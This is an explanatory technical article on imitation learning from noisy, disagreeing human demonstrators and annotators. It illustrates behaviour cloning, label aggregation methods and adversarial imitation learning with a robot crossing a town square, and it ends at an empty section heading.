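# Imitation learning from noisy crowd judgments

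## What changes when the expert is a crowd

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner, usually a robot or a piece of software, learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Engineers use it where showing good behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it, such as in driving, robotic manipulation, video games and text generation. The textbook case has one competent expert, but large datasets often come from many operators at many sites, and definitions have broadened to include groups. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as anything from one to N proficient agents, collectively. That definition works while the N agents are interchangeable. If they make mistakes, differ in ability or want different things, there may be no single expert to imitate, and what the learner learns depends on how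 their examples were combined.

As an example, a delivery robot has to cross a busy town square with a fountain in the middle and a cycle lane along the far side. Before it drives itself, a hundred people each steer it across several times by remote control, while software logs the sensor readings and the operator's actions.

### The vocabulary

The state, s, is the robot's position and speed and the positions of the people and bicycles around it at one moment. The action, a, is the command the robot receives in that state, made up of a steering angle and a speed. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a|s) might be 0.9 for "slow down" when a child runs across the robot's path. The human operators also have policies in this sense, although none of them could write theirs down. A trajectory is one crossing, logged as a sequence of states and actions.

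A reward is a number that measures how well an action serves the task. For example, it could be positive for delivering a parcel and negative for making a cyclist brake. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to find a policy with a high total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. In imitation learning, the agent normally sees no reward for the task, only what people did.

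The occupancy measure, ρ, combines what a policy does with where it goes. For a policy π it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where P is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor in front makes the values sum to one. With γ close to 1, ρ is roughly the share of its time that the robot spends doing a in s. Much of the field works with this quantity. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes adversarial imitation learning, which trains the policy against a classifier of human and machine behaviour, as an attempt to shrink the distance between the agent's state-action distribution and the expert's.

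### Behaviour cloning and its errors

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which treats the operator's action in each recorded state as correct and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions probable. The usual measure of error is the log loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recordings. For continuous commands such as a steering angle, many systems use the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

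The choice between log loss and squared error hardly affects the policy's training target when the data come from one consistent driver, but it matters a great deal when they come from a hundred. Suppose half the drivers pass the fountain on the left and half on the right. Given enough data and a flexible model, log loss is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so the robot goes left half the time. Squared error is smallest at the average, which sends the robot straight into the fountain. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey of robot learning, describes the same problem with a cup that people grasp by the handle or by the rim. It also cites an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, where a method able to represent several strategies succeeded 83.3% of the time and squared-error regression succeeded 6.7% of the time. Even a policy that can represent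 both routes may switch between them halfway across.

The frequencies are based on recorded moments, and some people contribute more moments than others. An operator who hesitates at the kerb for a minute produces more data about the kerb than one who sets off at once, so pooling the data without reweighting it gives the hesitant operator more influence there.

Behaviour cloning has an older problem, which would exist even with a single perfect driver. The policy learns only in states that the driver visited, so one small mistake can take the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it is likelier to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over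 T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with T² because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. For a crossing of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

In their remedy, DAgger, the current policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reached, and the policy trains again on everything collected so far. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately. u is small where an operator can recover in a few steps.

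A crowd complicates this remedy because its members can disagree. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that DAgger commonly assumes an expert who always gives the same action in the same state. If one operator corrects the robot to the left and another corrects it to the right in the same state, their corrections conflict even though they cover the states where the robot needs them.

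Errors may not always compound as badly as the T² figure suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with log loss and one fixed policy for all time steps, the number of demonstrations needed to copy a deterministic expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. For a stochastic expert, it can still grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. This matters for pooled data because, without names attached, a hundred operators who are each perfectly consistent look like one operator who chooses at random.

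Steering is harder still. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The exceptions to this result include policies that commit to several actions at a time and demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible trajectories. A hundred people wandering over different parts of the square might well provide that spread, but the theorem does not cover people who contradict each other, so it is at most a hint that a crowd could help.

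There is also evidence that compounding errors are only part of the explanation. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on an unlimited supply of simulated demonstrations that were narrow, smooth and plan-driven, like human ones. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly out-of-date state also did well, which compounding errors alone do not easily explain. Park and Levine suspect that another cause is that people follow plans the current state does not show. For example, an operator who has decided to go left keeps going left, but the decision cannot be read from the robot's position. Pooling demonstrations from several operators adds more hidden plans to the same states.

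### Four kinds of human signal

People can help by driving the robot or without touching the controls, and the two kinds of contribution have different gaps.

Pooled demonstrations are the richest signal because they show both where people go and what they do there. They also contain the habits of the people who made them. Santana lists overshot turns, hesitation and jerky movements among the flaws of human demonstrations, and notes that even a perfect copy of the demonstrations can perform badly.

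Action labels come from annotators, who look at a recorded state and mark what the robot should do next. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people to do this for a real robot arm through a web page; 78.7% of them had never worked with one. On the four tasks with timing data, a label took a median of 7 to 12 seconds. Raising the number of actions per labelled state from one to ten lifted the average success rate of one type of policy from 38.7% to 74.2%. Song and colleagues kept the alternative labels instead of taking a vote, since a robot sorting two cubes may pick up either first. A researcher checked every submission, including whether it fitted the strategy already chosen for the task, and the acceptance rate ranged from 51% to 98% depending on the task. The result is therefore good evidence for using crowd labels after someone has removed the errors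 and off-strategy ideas. Unlike demonstrations, action labels don't show where the actions lead.

Annotators can use scores or comparisons to judge how good a demonstration is. An annotator watches two crossings and picks the better one, or scores each, and doesn't need to be able to steer. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe using such rankings to fit a reward function that gives the preferred trajectories a higher total reward, then training a policy on that function. The drawback is that a judgment of a whole crossing doesn't identify which turn was bad.

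Judgments of human likeness are instead about whether a person or a machine produced the behaviour. The judge may be a human observer or, in adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator, which is a classifier that outputs the probability D that a piece of behaviour is human. The discriminator's training labels record only who produced each example, so nobody has to assess how good the behaviour is. For the same reason, D does not measure quality. A robot that hesitates at the kerb as people do should score well, even if hesitating is a flaw.

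### Three reasons why people disagree

Two operators reach the cycle lane in the same state. One stops and the other continues, and the log records their actions but not their reasons.

An error may be a slip, as when an operator pushes the joystick too far but would have stopped on another try. Such slips are roughly independent across people, so more data helps, and averaging cancels them if they fall evenly on both sides of the intended action.

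It may be a difference in skill. The operator who rolled on always does so, because she has not learned to judge the speed of a bicycle. More of her data will not help, but it would help to know who she is and give her less weight. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, write the idea down compactly. They model the data of demonstrator i as

ρ_i = α_i ρ_good + (1 − α_i) ρ_bad,

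where ρ_good and ρ_bad are the occupancy measures of an optimal and a suboptimal policy, and the expertise level α_i is the probability that a given recorded action came from the optimal one.

The operators may instead want different things. One is in a hurry, while the other would rather be late than startle a cyclist, and each could watch the other's crossing and still prefer her own. The formula can't represent this, because it assumes that everyone mixes the same good and bad ways of behaving, only in different proportions. A method built on it would have to treat someone's preference as a lack of skill.

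Averaging the crowd's inputs removes jitter, but it drives the robot into the fountain when the operators differ in style. It is also hard to tell from outside why operators differ. *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human takeovers, had three operators of varying experience each train a robot to hang mugs. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These percentages aren't enough to determine whether the operator who began at 34.6% was less skilled or just quicker to step in.

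### Two goals

When the expert is one excellent driver, copying the driver also means doing the task well, so much of the literature has had no reason to distinguish the two. Santana says behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues measure success against whatever policy produced the data and stress that it need not be optimal. Pan and colleagues aim to learn the optimal policy, and in their hardest setting every demonstrator has an expertise level between 0.05 and 0.15. At least 85% of that data comes from the bad component, so a policy that copied it faithfully would fail by their standard.

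The cycle lane example shows why one policy cannot always serve both goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of the 100 operators roll straight out and 30 wait for a gap, and that all contribute equally to the data. A cyclist has to brake in 10% of crossings when the operator rolls straight out and in 1% when the operator waits.

| Policy | Chance of rolling out | Crossings in which a cyclist brakes |
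|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the population | 70% | 7.3% |
| Follow the majority | 100% | 10% |
| Follow the best operators | 0% | 1% |
| Halfway between population and best | 35% | 4.2% |

The compromise in the last row imitates the crowd poorly and still makes cyclists brake four times as often as the careful operators do. The majority rule does worst because the skilled operators are outnumbered here. If 95 operators had waited and five had slipped up, the majority would have agreed with the best operators, and a copy of the whole population would have been only slightly worse, at about 1.5%. Applying squared error to speed would instead make the robot creep into the lane at 70% of normal speed, which none of the hundred operators ever did.

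The third row looks like the obvious choice for a robot delivering parcels. If the engineers also want to test it in a simulator, where artificial operators steer other robots across the same square, those operators should roll out 70% of the time, mistakes included. Otherwise the test will make the square look safer than it is. And if the 70 were in a hurry while the 30 were not, "best" has no meaning until somebody decides how to weigh the time saved against making a cyclist brake.

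## How many noisy judgments become one label

Suppose five annotators each mark the same recorded frame of the robot at the cycle lane "stop" or "go". The training program usually needs one label for the frame, so an aggregation rule combines their five answers. For now, assume that all the annotators want the same thing and that one of the two answers is right, so every disagreement comes from a slip or a lack of skill.

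### Majority vote

If each annotator is right with probability p and they err independently, the majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five independent annotators are each right with probability p = 0.7, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. With 25 annotators, this rises to 98%. Voting only helps when annotators are right more often than not. At p = 0.4, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a bigger crowd does worse.

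The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on annotators judging independently. Suppose that on 30% of frames all five copy one shared answer, perhaps from a forum thread, and that this answer is also right 70% of the time. The majority is then right on 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 70% of frames, or about 80%, which is four points lower than with independent judgments. Even an unlimited crowd would reach only 91%, because on the copied frames it is no more accurate than one annotator. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) describes a worse case, in which one expert is outvoted by a majority of novices who all give the same wrong label.

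### Weighted votes

If the engineers know how reliable each annotator is, Bayes' theorem tells them how to combine the votes. Let p_j be the probability that annotator j is right, and suppose that "stop" and "go" are equally likely beforehand. A "stop" vote from annotator j is p_j/(1 − p_j) times as probable when stopping is right as when going is right. For independent annotators these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

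log [P(stop | votes) / P(go | votes)] = Σ_j y_j log(p_j/(1 − p_j)),

where y_j is +1 for a "stop" vote and −1 for a "go" vote. Each person's vote therefore has a weight of log(p_j/(1 − p_j)).

For example, one annotator who is 90% reliable says "stop" and three who are 60% reliable say "go". Her vote multiplies the odds of "stop" by 9, and theirs divide them by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The resulting odds are about 2.7 to 1 for "stop", a probability of 0.73, although a majority vote would have chosen "go". It would take six annotators of 60% reliability to outweigh her.

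Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has a negative weight of the same size as the 90% annotator's positive weight. So a person who is consistently wrong is as informative as one who is consistently right, provided the engineers know which is which.

### Reliability without the right answers

Engineers usually don't know the weights in advance, and measuring them seems to require the labels they are looking for. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem for patient records, where the true response may be unavailable, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They used the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they called slow but sure. It alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each observer's error rates.

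In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same ten frames "stop" or "go". They all agree on six, Chloe disagrees with the other two on three, and Ben disagrees with the other two on one. For simplicity, we assume each person is as reliable on "stop" frames as on "go" frames.

1. Estimate the labels from the votes. A unanimous answer gets a probability of 1, and a two-to-one answer gets 2/3.
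2. Score each annotator against these probabilities. Ana earns 6 points for the unanimous frames and 4 × 2/3 for the others, so her estimated reliability is 87%. Ben gets 83% and Chloe 77%.
3. Recalculate the labels, weighting the votes by these reliabilities. On the frames where Chloe disagrees, the probability that Ana and Ben are right rises from 67% to 91%.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat until the numbers settle.

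| Estimated reliability | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 87% | 83% | 77% |
| Second round | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| After many rounds | 100% | 90% | 70% |

Ana gets a perfect score because she was never in the minority. Ten frames are too few to justify that much trust. Raykar and colleagues therefore allow for a prior on each annotator's reliability, which makes estimates less extreme when there is little data. The prior also lets engineers give a known expert more weight from the start.

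A single reliability figure is also too coarse for annotators who miss real dangers more often than they see false ones. Raykar and colleagues give each annotator two figures. Sensitivity here is the probability of saying "stop" when stopping is right, and specificity is the probability of saying "go" when going is right. Suppose ten annotators each have a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.9, and four of them say "stop". A majority vote would send the robot into the lane. But a "stop" vote is four times as likely on a "stop" frame as on a "go" frame, while a "go" vote is only 1.5 times as likely on a "go" frame as on a "stop" frame, so the ten votes favour stopping by 4⁴/1.5⁶, or about 22 to 1.

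Raykar and colleagues also train a classifier inside the loop. If μ_i is the current probability that frame i is a "stop" frame, and y_ij is 1 when annotator j says "stop" and 0 otherwise, each round sets

sensitivity_j = Σ_i μ_i y_ij / Σ_i μ_i,

specificity_j = Σ_i (1 − μ_i)(1 − y_ij) / Σ_i (1 − μ_i).

It then fits the classifier to the μ_i and uses the classifier's predictions as the prior odds when it next updates the μ_i. Without a classifier, the prior odds come from a single overall rate of "stop" frames, and the method becomes similar to Dawid and Skene's.

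To test the method, they simulated two good and three weak radiologists labelling 2,115 mammogram regions whose true labels were known from biopsies. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant region above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.913 with EM, 0.882 with majority voting and 0.915 with the biopsy results. With one simulated expert and seven novices, the AUC of the estimated labels themselves was 0.967 for EM and 0.872 for majority voting. These simulated radiologists erred in exactly the way the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, EM still improved the classifier's AUC over majority voting, from 0.828 to 0.879, but hardly improved that of the estimated labels, from 0.937 to 0.944.

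The method depends heavily on two assumptions that Raykar and colleagues say are not true in practice. The first is that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, but some cases are easy for almost everyone. Nearly all radiologists spot an advanced cancer, for example. The second is that each annotator is equally good on every kind of case. In the square, someone might judge pedestrians well and bicycles badly.

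For continuous labels such as steering angles, the same approach averages the labels, weighting each annotator by the inverse of their error variance. In a simulation with three very noisy and two accurate radiologists measuring polyps, a model trained this way had a typical error of 1.99 mm, compared with 2.89 mm for the plain average. Like any average, the weighted average can still point the robot at the fountain when skilled annotators disagree about which side to take.

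### Why the answer can come out inverted

EM uses only the agreement between annotators, and two opposite explanations of that agreement give the recorded votes the same probability. Ana, Ben and Chloe could be right 100%, 90% and 70% of the time, or every estimated label could be wrong, which would make them right 0%, 10% and 30% of the time. Using a logistic classifier doesn't rule out either explanation, because reversing the sign of its coefficients reverses its predictions.

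The solution EM finds depends on where it starts, because EM is only certain to reach a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves. Raykar and colleagues start from the majority vote. When most annotators are better than chance, this normally leads to the solution with the labels the right way round. If most of them share a misconception, for example that bicycles always give way to robots, EM can converge on the inverted labels and give its lowest scores to the few annotators who were right.

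### Crowd-PrefRL and the spectral meta-learner

The same reasoning applies when annotators compare two clips of behaviour instead of naming an action. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, have every annotator compare the same pairs, combine the answers into one preference per pair, and train a policy on a reward function fitted to those preferences. They combine the answers with the spectral meta-learner, a rule that Parisi and colleagues derived in 2014:

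label for pair k = sign(Σ_j v_j y_jk),

where y_jk is +1 if annotator j prefers the first clip and −1 if they prefer the second.

The weights v_j come from the covariances between annotators, which measure how far two people's answers rise and fall together. If errors are independent and either clip is equally likely to be the better one, the covariance between two annotators is (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1). It is 0.64 for two people who are 90% reliable and 0.04 for two who are 60% reliable. Apart from its diagonal, the table of covariances is therefore a list of the annotators' skills, 2p_j − 1, multiplied by itself. The table's leading eigenvector, the set of weights that best reproduces the table, approximates this list. This method doesn't require rounds of guessing. It does require a trustworthy majority, as before, because reversing all the eigenvector's signs gives an equally good fit. Chhan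 and colleagues assume that most of the crowd shares one idea of good behaviour.

A simulation drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and the advantage was larger the more the annotators varied in skill. The spectral labels were also more accurate than the best single annotator in nearly every crowd.

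Chhan and colleagues tested whether such a small gain matters by training agents on three simulated locomotion tasks. They chose a crowd of 15 for which spectral labels were about four points more accurate than majority labels. In all three tasks, agents trained on the spectral labels earned more reward than agents trained on the majority labels. The difference was generally smaller with a second crowd, for which the two rules were about equally accurate. The first crowd was at the favourable end of the range, so most crowds should gain less.

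Another experiment dropped the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Eleven of 15 simulated annotators wanted a hopping robot to move forward, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the majority's weights were above roughly zero and the minority's were below. With 150 annotators split 110 to 40, clustering the weights automatically found the two groups, and labels estimated separately for each group were wrong at most about 1% of the time. Later in training, when the robot could do both, the groups stopped disagreeing about the clips and the method no longer found a minority.

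Detecting a minority is useful, but the voting formula gives it a negative weight, which turns each of its votes for high jumps into a vote against them. An engineer who computes the labels without inspecting the weights would use the minority's preferences in reverse. The experiments used only simulated annotators, each of whom answered every question, which would be expensive with a real crowd.

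### Trusting, ignoring or inverting

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use negative weights on purpose, and their method doesn't need two annotators to judge the same pair. They learn one reward function R for everybody and a trust value w_k for each annotator. The probability that annotator k prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

σ(w_k [R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A positive w_k means that the annotator tends to prefer what the reward function ranks higher. A value near zero means that the answers are unrelated to it, so they hardly affect the reward. A negative value means that the annotator reliably prefers the worse trajectory, and training then uses those answers in reverse.

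Reversing the sign of R and of every w_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the inversion problem returns, and here it would train a robot to do the opposite of the task. Hosseini and colleagues deal with it by setting every reward to zero and every trust value to the same positive number before training. The first update is then close to an unweighted vote, and later updates reinforce whichever side won. They compared this with a large random starting reward, using 200 runs for each mix of simulated annotators:

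| Annotators | Right way up, starting from zero | Right way up, starting at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The last row shows that starting from zero only makes the method follow the majority. In a wider test with ten annotators, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

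The method improved results substantially in simulated robot tasks with three reliable annotators and one who always preferred the worse clip. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, its success rate was about 85%, compared with about half that for a method that filters out suspicious comparisons and near zero for the standard method, which weights all annotators equally. An annotator who always preferred the worse clip often helped more than one who guessed. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, replacing one of three guessers with such an annotator raised the score from 263 to 533.

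A real annotator is unlikely to be wrong so consistently. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an annotator who reversed only some answers, the learned trust was close to zero or slightly positive, so the method tended to ignore that annotator's answers rather than invert them. The people most likely to disagree consistently with a real crowd may want something different, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting their answers could override valid preferences.

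### Agreement beyond chance

Another approach estimates nobody's reliability. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, change how training scores a policy against noisy labels. The policy earns credit for agreeing with the label of each state, and loses credit for agreeing with labels drawn at random from other states:

score = agreement with the matching labels − ξ × agreement with shuffled labels,

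where ξ sets the size of the penalty.

If the four labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and ξ = 1, a policy that reproduces all four agrees with them completely. It would also match shuffled labels with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so its score is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A policy that always answers 1 agrees with 75% of the labels whether or not they are shuffled, so it scores zero and gets no credit for having learned that 1 is common.

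With two actions and ξ = 1, the best policy under this score chooses "stop" wherever the share of "stop" labels is above the dataset average, even if it is below half. This helps when annotators miss danger. If 40% of the labels on "stop" frames are "stop", and 10% of those on "go" frames are, majority voting labels every frame "go", while the adjusted score separates the two kinds of frame correctly. The correction depends on errors being equally common in every state with the same right answer. If 75% of all labels are "stop", a frame with 60% "stop" labels becomes a "go" frame, which is a mistake if the right answer was "stop" and the frame was just harder to judge.

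Wang and colleagues prove that the policy's error rate shrinks towards zero as the number of labels N grows, provided that the error rates for the two actions, e₊ and e₋, add up to less than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(1 + ξ)/(1 − e₊ − e₋) × √(2 log(2/δ)/N).

If both error rates are 30%, the fraction is 2.5 times as large as with perfect labels, so the same guarantee needs 6.25 times as much data. The condition on the error rates again rules out inverted labels.

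Wang and colleagues tested imitation learning with noisy labels from game-playing agents whose training had stopped at about 70% to 90% of full performance. On the Atari game Pong, the imperfect agent scored 15.1, ordinary behaviour cloning 14.7 and the adjusted version 18.8. On Boxing, the scores were 67.5, 56.2 and 75.6. On Freeway, raising the penalty size ξ from 0.5 to 1 cut the score from 22.4 to 8.9. The researchers suggest that some of the improvement over ordinary cloning may come from the penalty favouring decisive policies, which helps when the right behaviour is deterministic. Each dataset came from a single unfinished agent, so the results give little evidence of how the method would work with crowds whose members make different mistakes.

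### Labels on states the learner reaches

So far the frames have come from a fixed recording, whereas DAgger collects labels on states that the learner reaches. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) analyse the case where these labels are noisy in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*. In their model, an annotator's answer in each state is random, and the learner aims to choose the most probable answer in every state.

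They prove that achieving this goal from recordings alone can be impractical. In some tasks of H steps, any method that learns only from recordings of a noisy demonstrator needs a number of them that grows like 2^H, even if the demonstrator picks the right action at least 25 percentage points more often than any other in every state that matters. For example, suppose the demonstrator in a 20-step task picks the right one of two actions 62.5% of the time, and a single mistake leaves the correct route for good. Only about one recording in 12,000 would follow the route to the end, so the data would contain almost no examples of its later states. The result doesn't contradict the guarantees of Foster and colleagues, which need fewer recordings but are for copying the demonstrator's behaviour, noise included.

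A learner that requests labels during its own attempts can avoid the problem. It takes the action it estimates to be most likely, moves to the next state and requests a label there if its estimate is still uncertain. Over many attempts it collects enough noisy answers near the start to get those steps right, which lets it reach the later states. The bound on its total loss depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the annotator's most likely answer and the runner-up. For a margin of at least ε, the bound includes a term that grows with 1/ε², so narrowing the gap from 20 points to 2 makes that term 100 times as large. Only states that the target policy would visit count towards this penalty for small margins. An annotator can therefore be unsure what to do on the far side of the fountain without weakening the bound, if a robot following the target policy never goes there.

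Sekhari and colleagues extend the guarantee to several annotators, who may each be skilled in different places. The engineer chooses the aggregation rule, and that choice can change the target. Suppose that at the kerb Ana says "stop" 90% of the time, while Ben and Chloe each say "go" 55% of the time.

- Picking an annotator at random gives "stop" a probability of 60%, so the target policy stops.
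- Counting each person's most likely answer gives two votes to one for "go".
- Counting only people with a margin above, say, 50 points leaves Ana, so the target policy stops.

The theorem bounds how far the learner falls short of the chosen target, but the engineer can't use it to decide which target is right. In tests on balancing a simulated pole, with one annotator and with several, the method made far fewer queries than learners that query in every state, and matched their performance.

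### What a hard vote discards

A hard label records only the winning answer. If 60 of 100 annotators say "stop" and 40 say "go", the label is "stop". Behaviour cloning then teaches the robot to stop every time, just as it would if all 100 had agreed. The 60% figure can't be recovered from the labels, so they can't be used to make the simulator's artificial operators stop 60% of the time.

The split can also show how much better one option is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) points out that annotators' mistakes reveal how close two options are, because a perfectly rational annotator would pick the better one every time, whatever the gap. In the paper's model, the odds of choosing the better option are e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in reward and β measures the annotator's rationality. At the same β, a 90/10 split implies a difference 5.4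 times as large as a 60/40 split does, but a hard vote gives both splits the same label. The paper assumes that each annotator's β is known, and without it the size of the gap remains uncertain.

A soft label keeps a probability for each action. The simplest way to make one is to treat every annotator's answer as a separate training example. If annotators split 60/40, log loss then trains the policy towards those probabilities. This suits frames where both actions are acceptable, such as when Song and colleagues' robot could pick up either cube first. But soft labels also preserve the annotators' errors. If stopping is right and each annotator is 70% reliable, the policy learns to roll out 30% of the time, however many people label the frame. A majority vote among 25 such annotators would be wrong on only about 2% of these frames.

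The raw split and the probability μ that EM produces are both soft labels, but the split describes how the annotators voted, while μ is the probability that "stop" is the one right answer. Suppose 100 independent annotators, each 60% reliable, split 60 to 40. The surplus of 20 votes gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1, so μ is 0.9997. With a large crowd, training on EM's soft labels is therefore almost the same as training on hard ones. Only a policy trained on the raw split can both reproduce the crowd's disagreement and, if needed, take the majority's choice when it acts.

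## How a discriminator turns mixed human behaviour into a policy

The methods so far rely on people judging actions or clips, but adversarial imitation learning needs only recordings. The engineers put all the operators' crossings into one dataset marked "human" and the robot's own attempts into another marked "agent". A discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and the robot earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. There are no votes to combine, so each operator's influence depends on the dataset's contents and on how the training works.

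### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard method, GAIL. It starts with the human recordings and an untrained policy, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and log the states it reaches and the actions it takes. Each run is a rollout.
2. Train the discriminator D on state–action pairs from both datasets, so that its output rises on the human pairs and falls on the agent's.
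3. Use D to give every pair in the rollouts a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to increase its total reward, but only by a small step.

Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the agent produced the behaviour. With D as the probability that it is human, their reward is −log(1 − D(s,a)), which grows as D approaches 1. The whole procedure looks for a solution to

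min_π max_D E_human[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

E_human is an average over the human recordings, and E_π is an average over the rollouts. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, and λ is the weight on that entropy. A positive λ makes the final policy somewhat more random than the people it copies. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their nine tasks, and the calculations below also use zero.

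For a single state–action pair, the part of the objective that contains D is ρ_human log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Its derivative is zero when ρ_human/D = ρ_π/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D*(s,a) = ρ_human(s,a) / (ρ_human(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)).

If people do something three times as often as the agent does, D* is 0.75. Putting D* back into the objective gives 2 JS(ρ_human, ρ_π) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

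JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. JS has the same property, so the policy that minimises the objective has the same occupancy measure as the humans.

Occupancy measures include how often a policy reaches each state. Behaviour cloning ignores this, so it doesn't correct a robot that visits some states too often. Suppose people spend 1% of their time beside the flower beds and the robot spends 5% there. Even if the robot chooses its actions there in the same proportions as people do, D* is only 1/6 for each action. Reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, so the robot learns to avoid the earlier turns that lead to the flower beds.

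Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, tested how much this matters. On a simulated running task with four demonstrations, behaviour cloning scored −62, while two adversarial methods scored 8,043 and 7,924. The adversarial methods minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions, so the researchers attribute the advantage to matching states rather than to the choice of divergence. Ho and Ermon found similar results on a simulated humanoid. GAIL equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, although behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a simple reaching task. In both studies the expert was a single trained program, so the results provide little evidence about crowds.

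### One update

At the fountain, people go left 60% of the time. The robot currently goes left 90% of the time, and it reaches the fountain as often as they do. D* is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 for left and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 for right. The table shows how the rewards change with the robot's behaviour:

| Robot goes left | D* for left | D* for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
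| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

In the first row, going right earns more reward, so the update makes the robot go right more often. At 60/40 the two rewards are equal, and the update stops favouring either direction. If the robot overshoots to 40/60, the update moves it back towards 60/40.

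The robot has to change its policy in small steps because each row's reward is valid only for that row's policy. A policy that maximised the first row's reward would always go right. D* for left would then be 1, and the next update would send the robot back to the left.

Other adversarial methods use the same discriminator with a different reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare four of them, written here in terms of ℓ = log(ρ_human/ρ_π), which equals log D* − log(1 − D*). The last two columns give the rewards when the robot goes left 90% of the time:

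| Method | Reward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D | −0.92 | −0.22 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −0.41 | 1.39 |
| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | −5.55 |

The first three give a higher reward for going right, as they should. FAIRL, which Ghasemipour and colleagues devised, gives a higher reward for going left, which the robot already does too often. They prove that FAIRL's expected reward is proportional to −KL(ρ_human‖ρ_π), so a higher expected reward means a better match. But the proof doesn't cover changing the policy while D stays fixed, which is what each update does. In this example, such an update makes the match worse. FAIRL did about as well as AIRL in experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, but poorly in those by Chirra and colleagues.

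### What the policy converges to on pooled data

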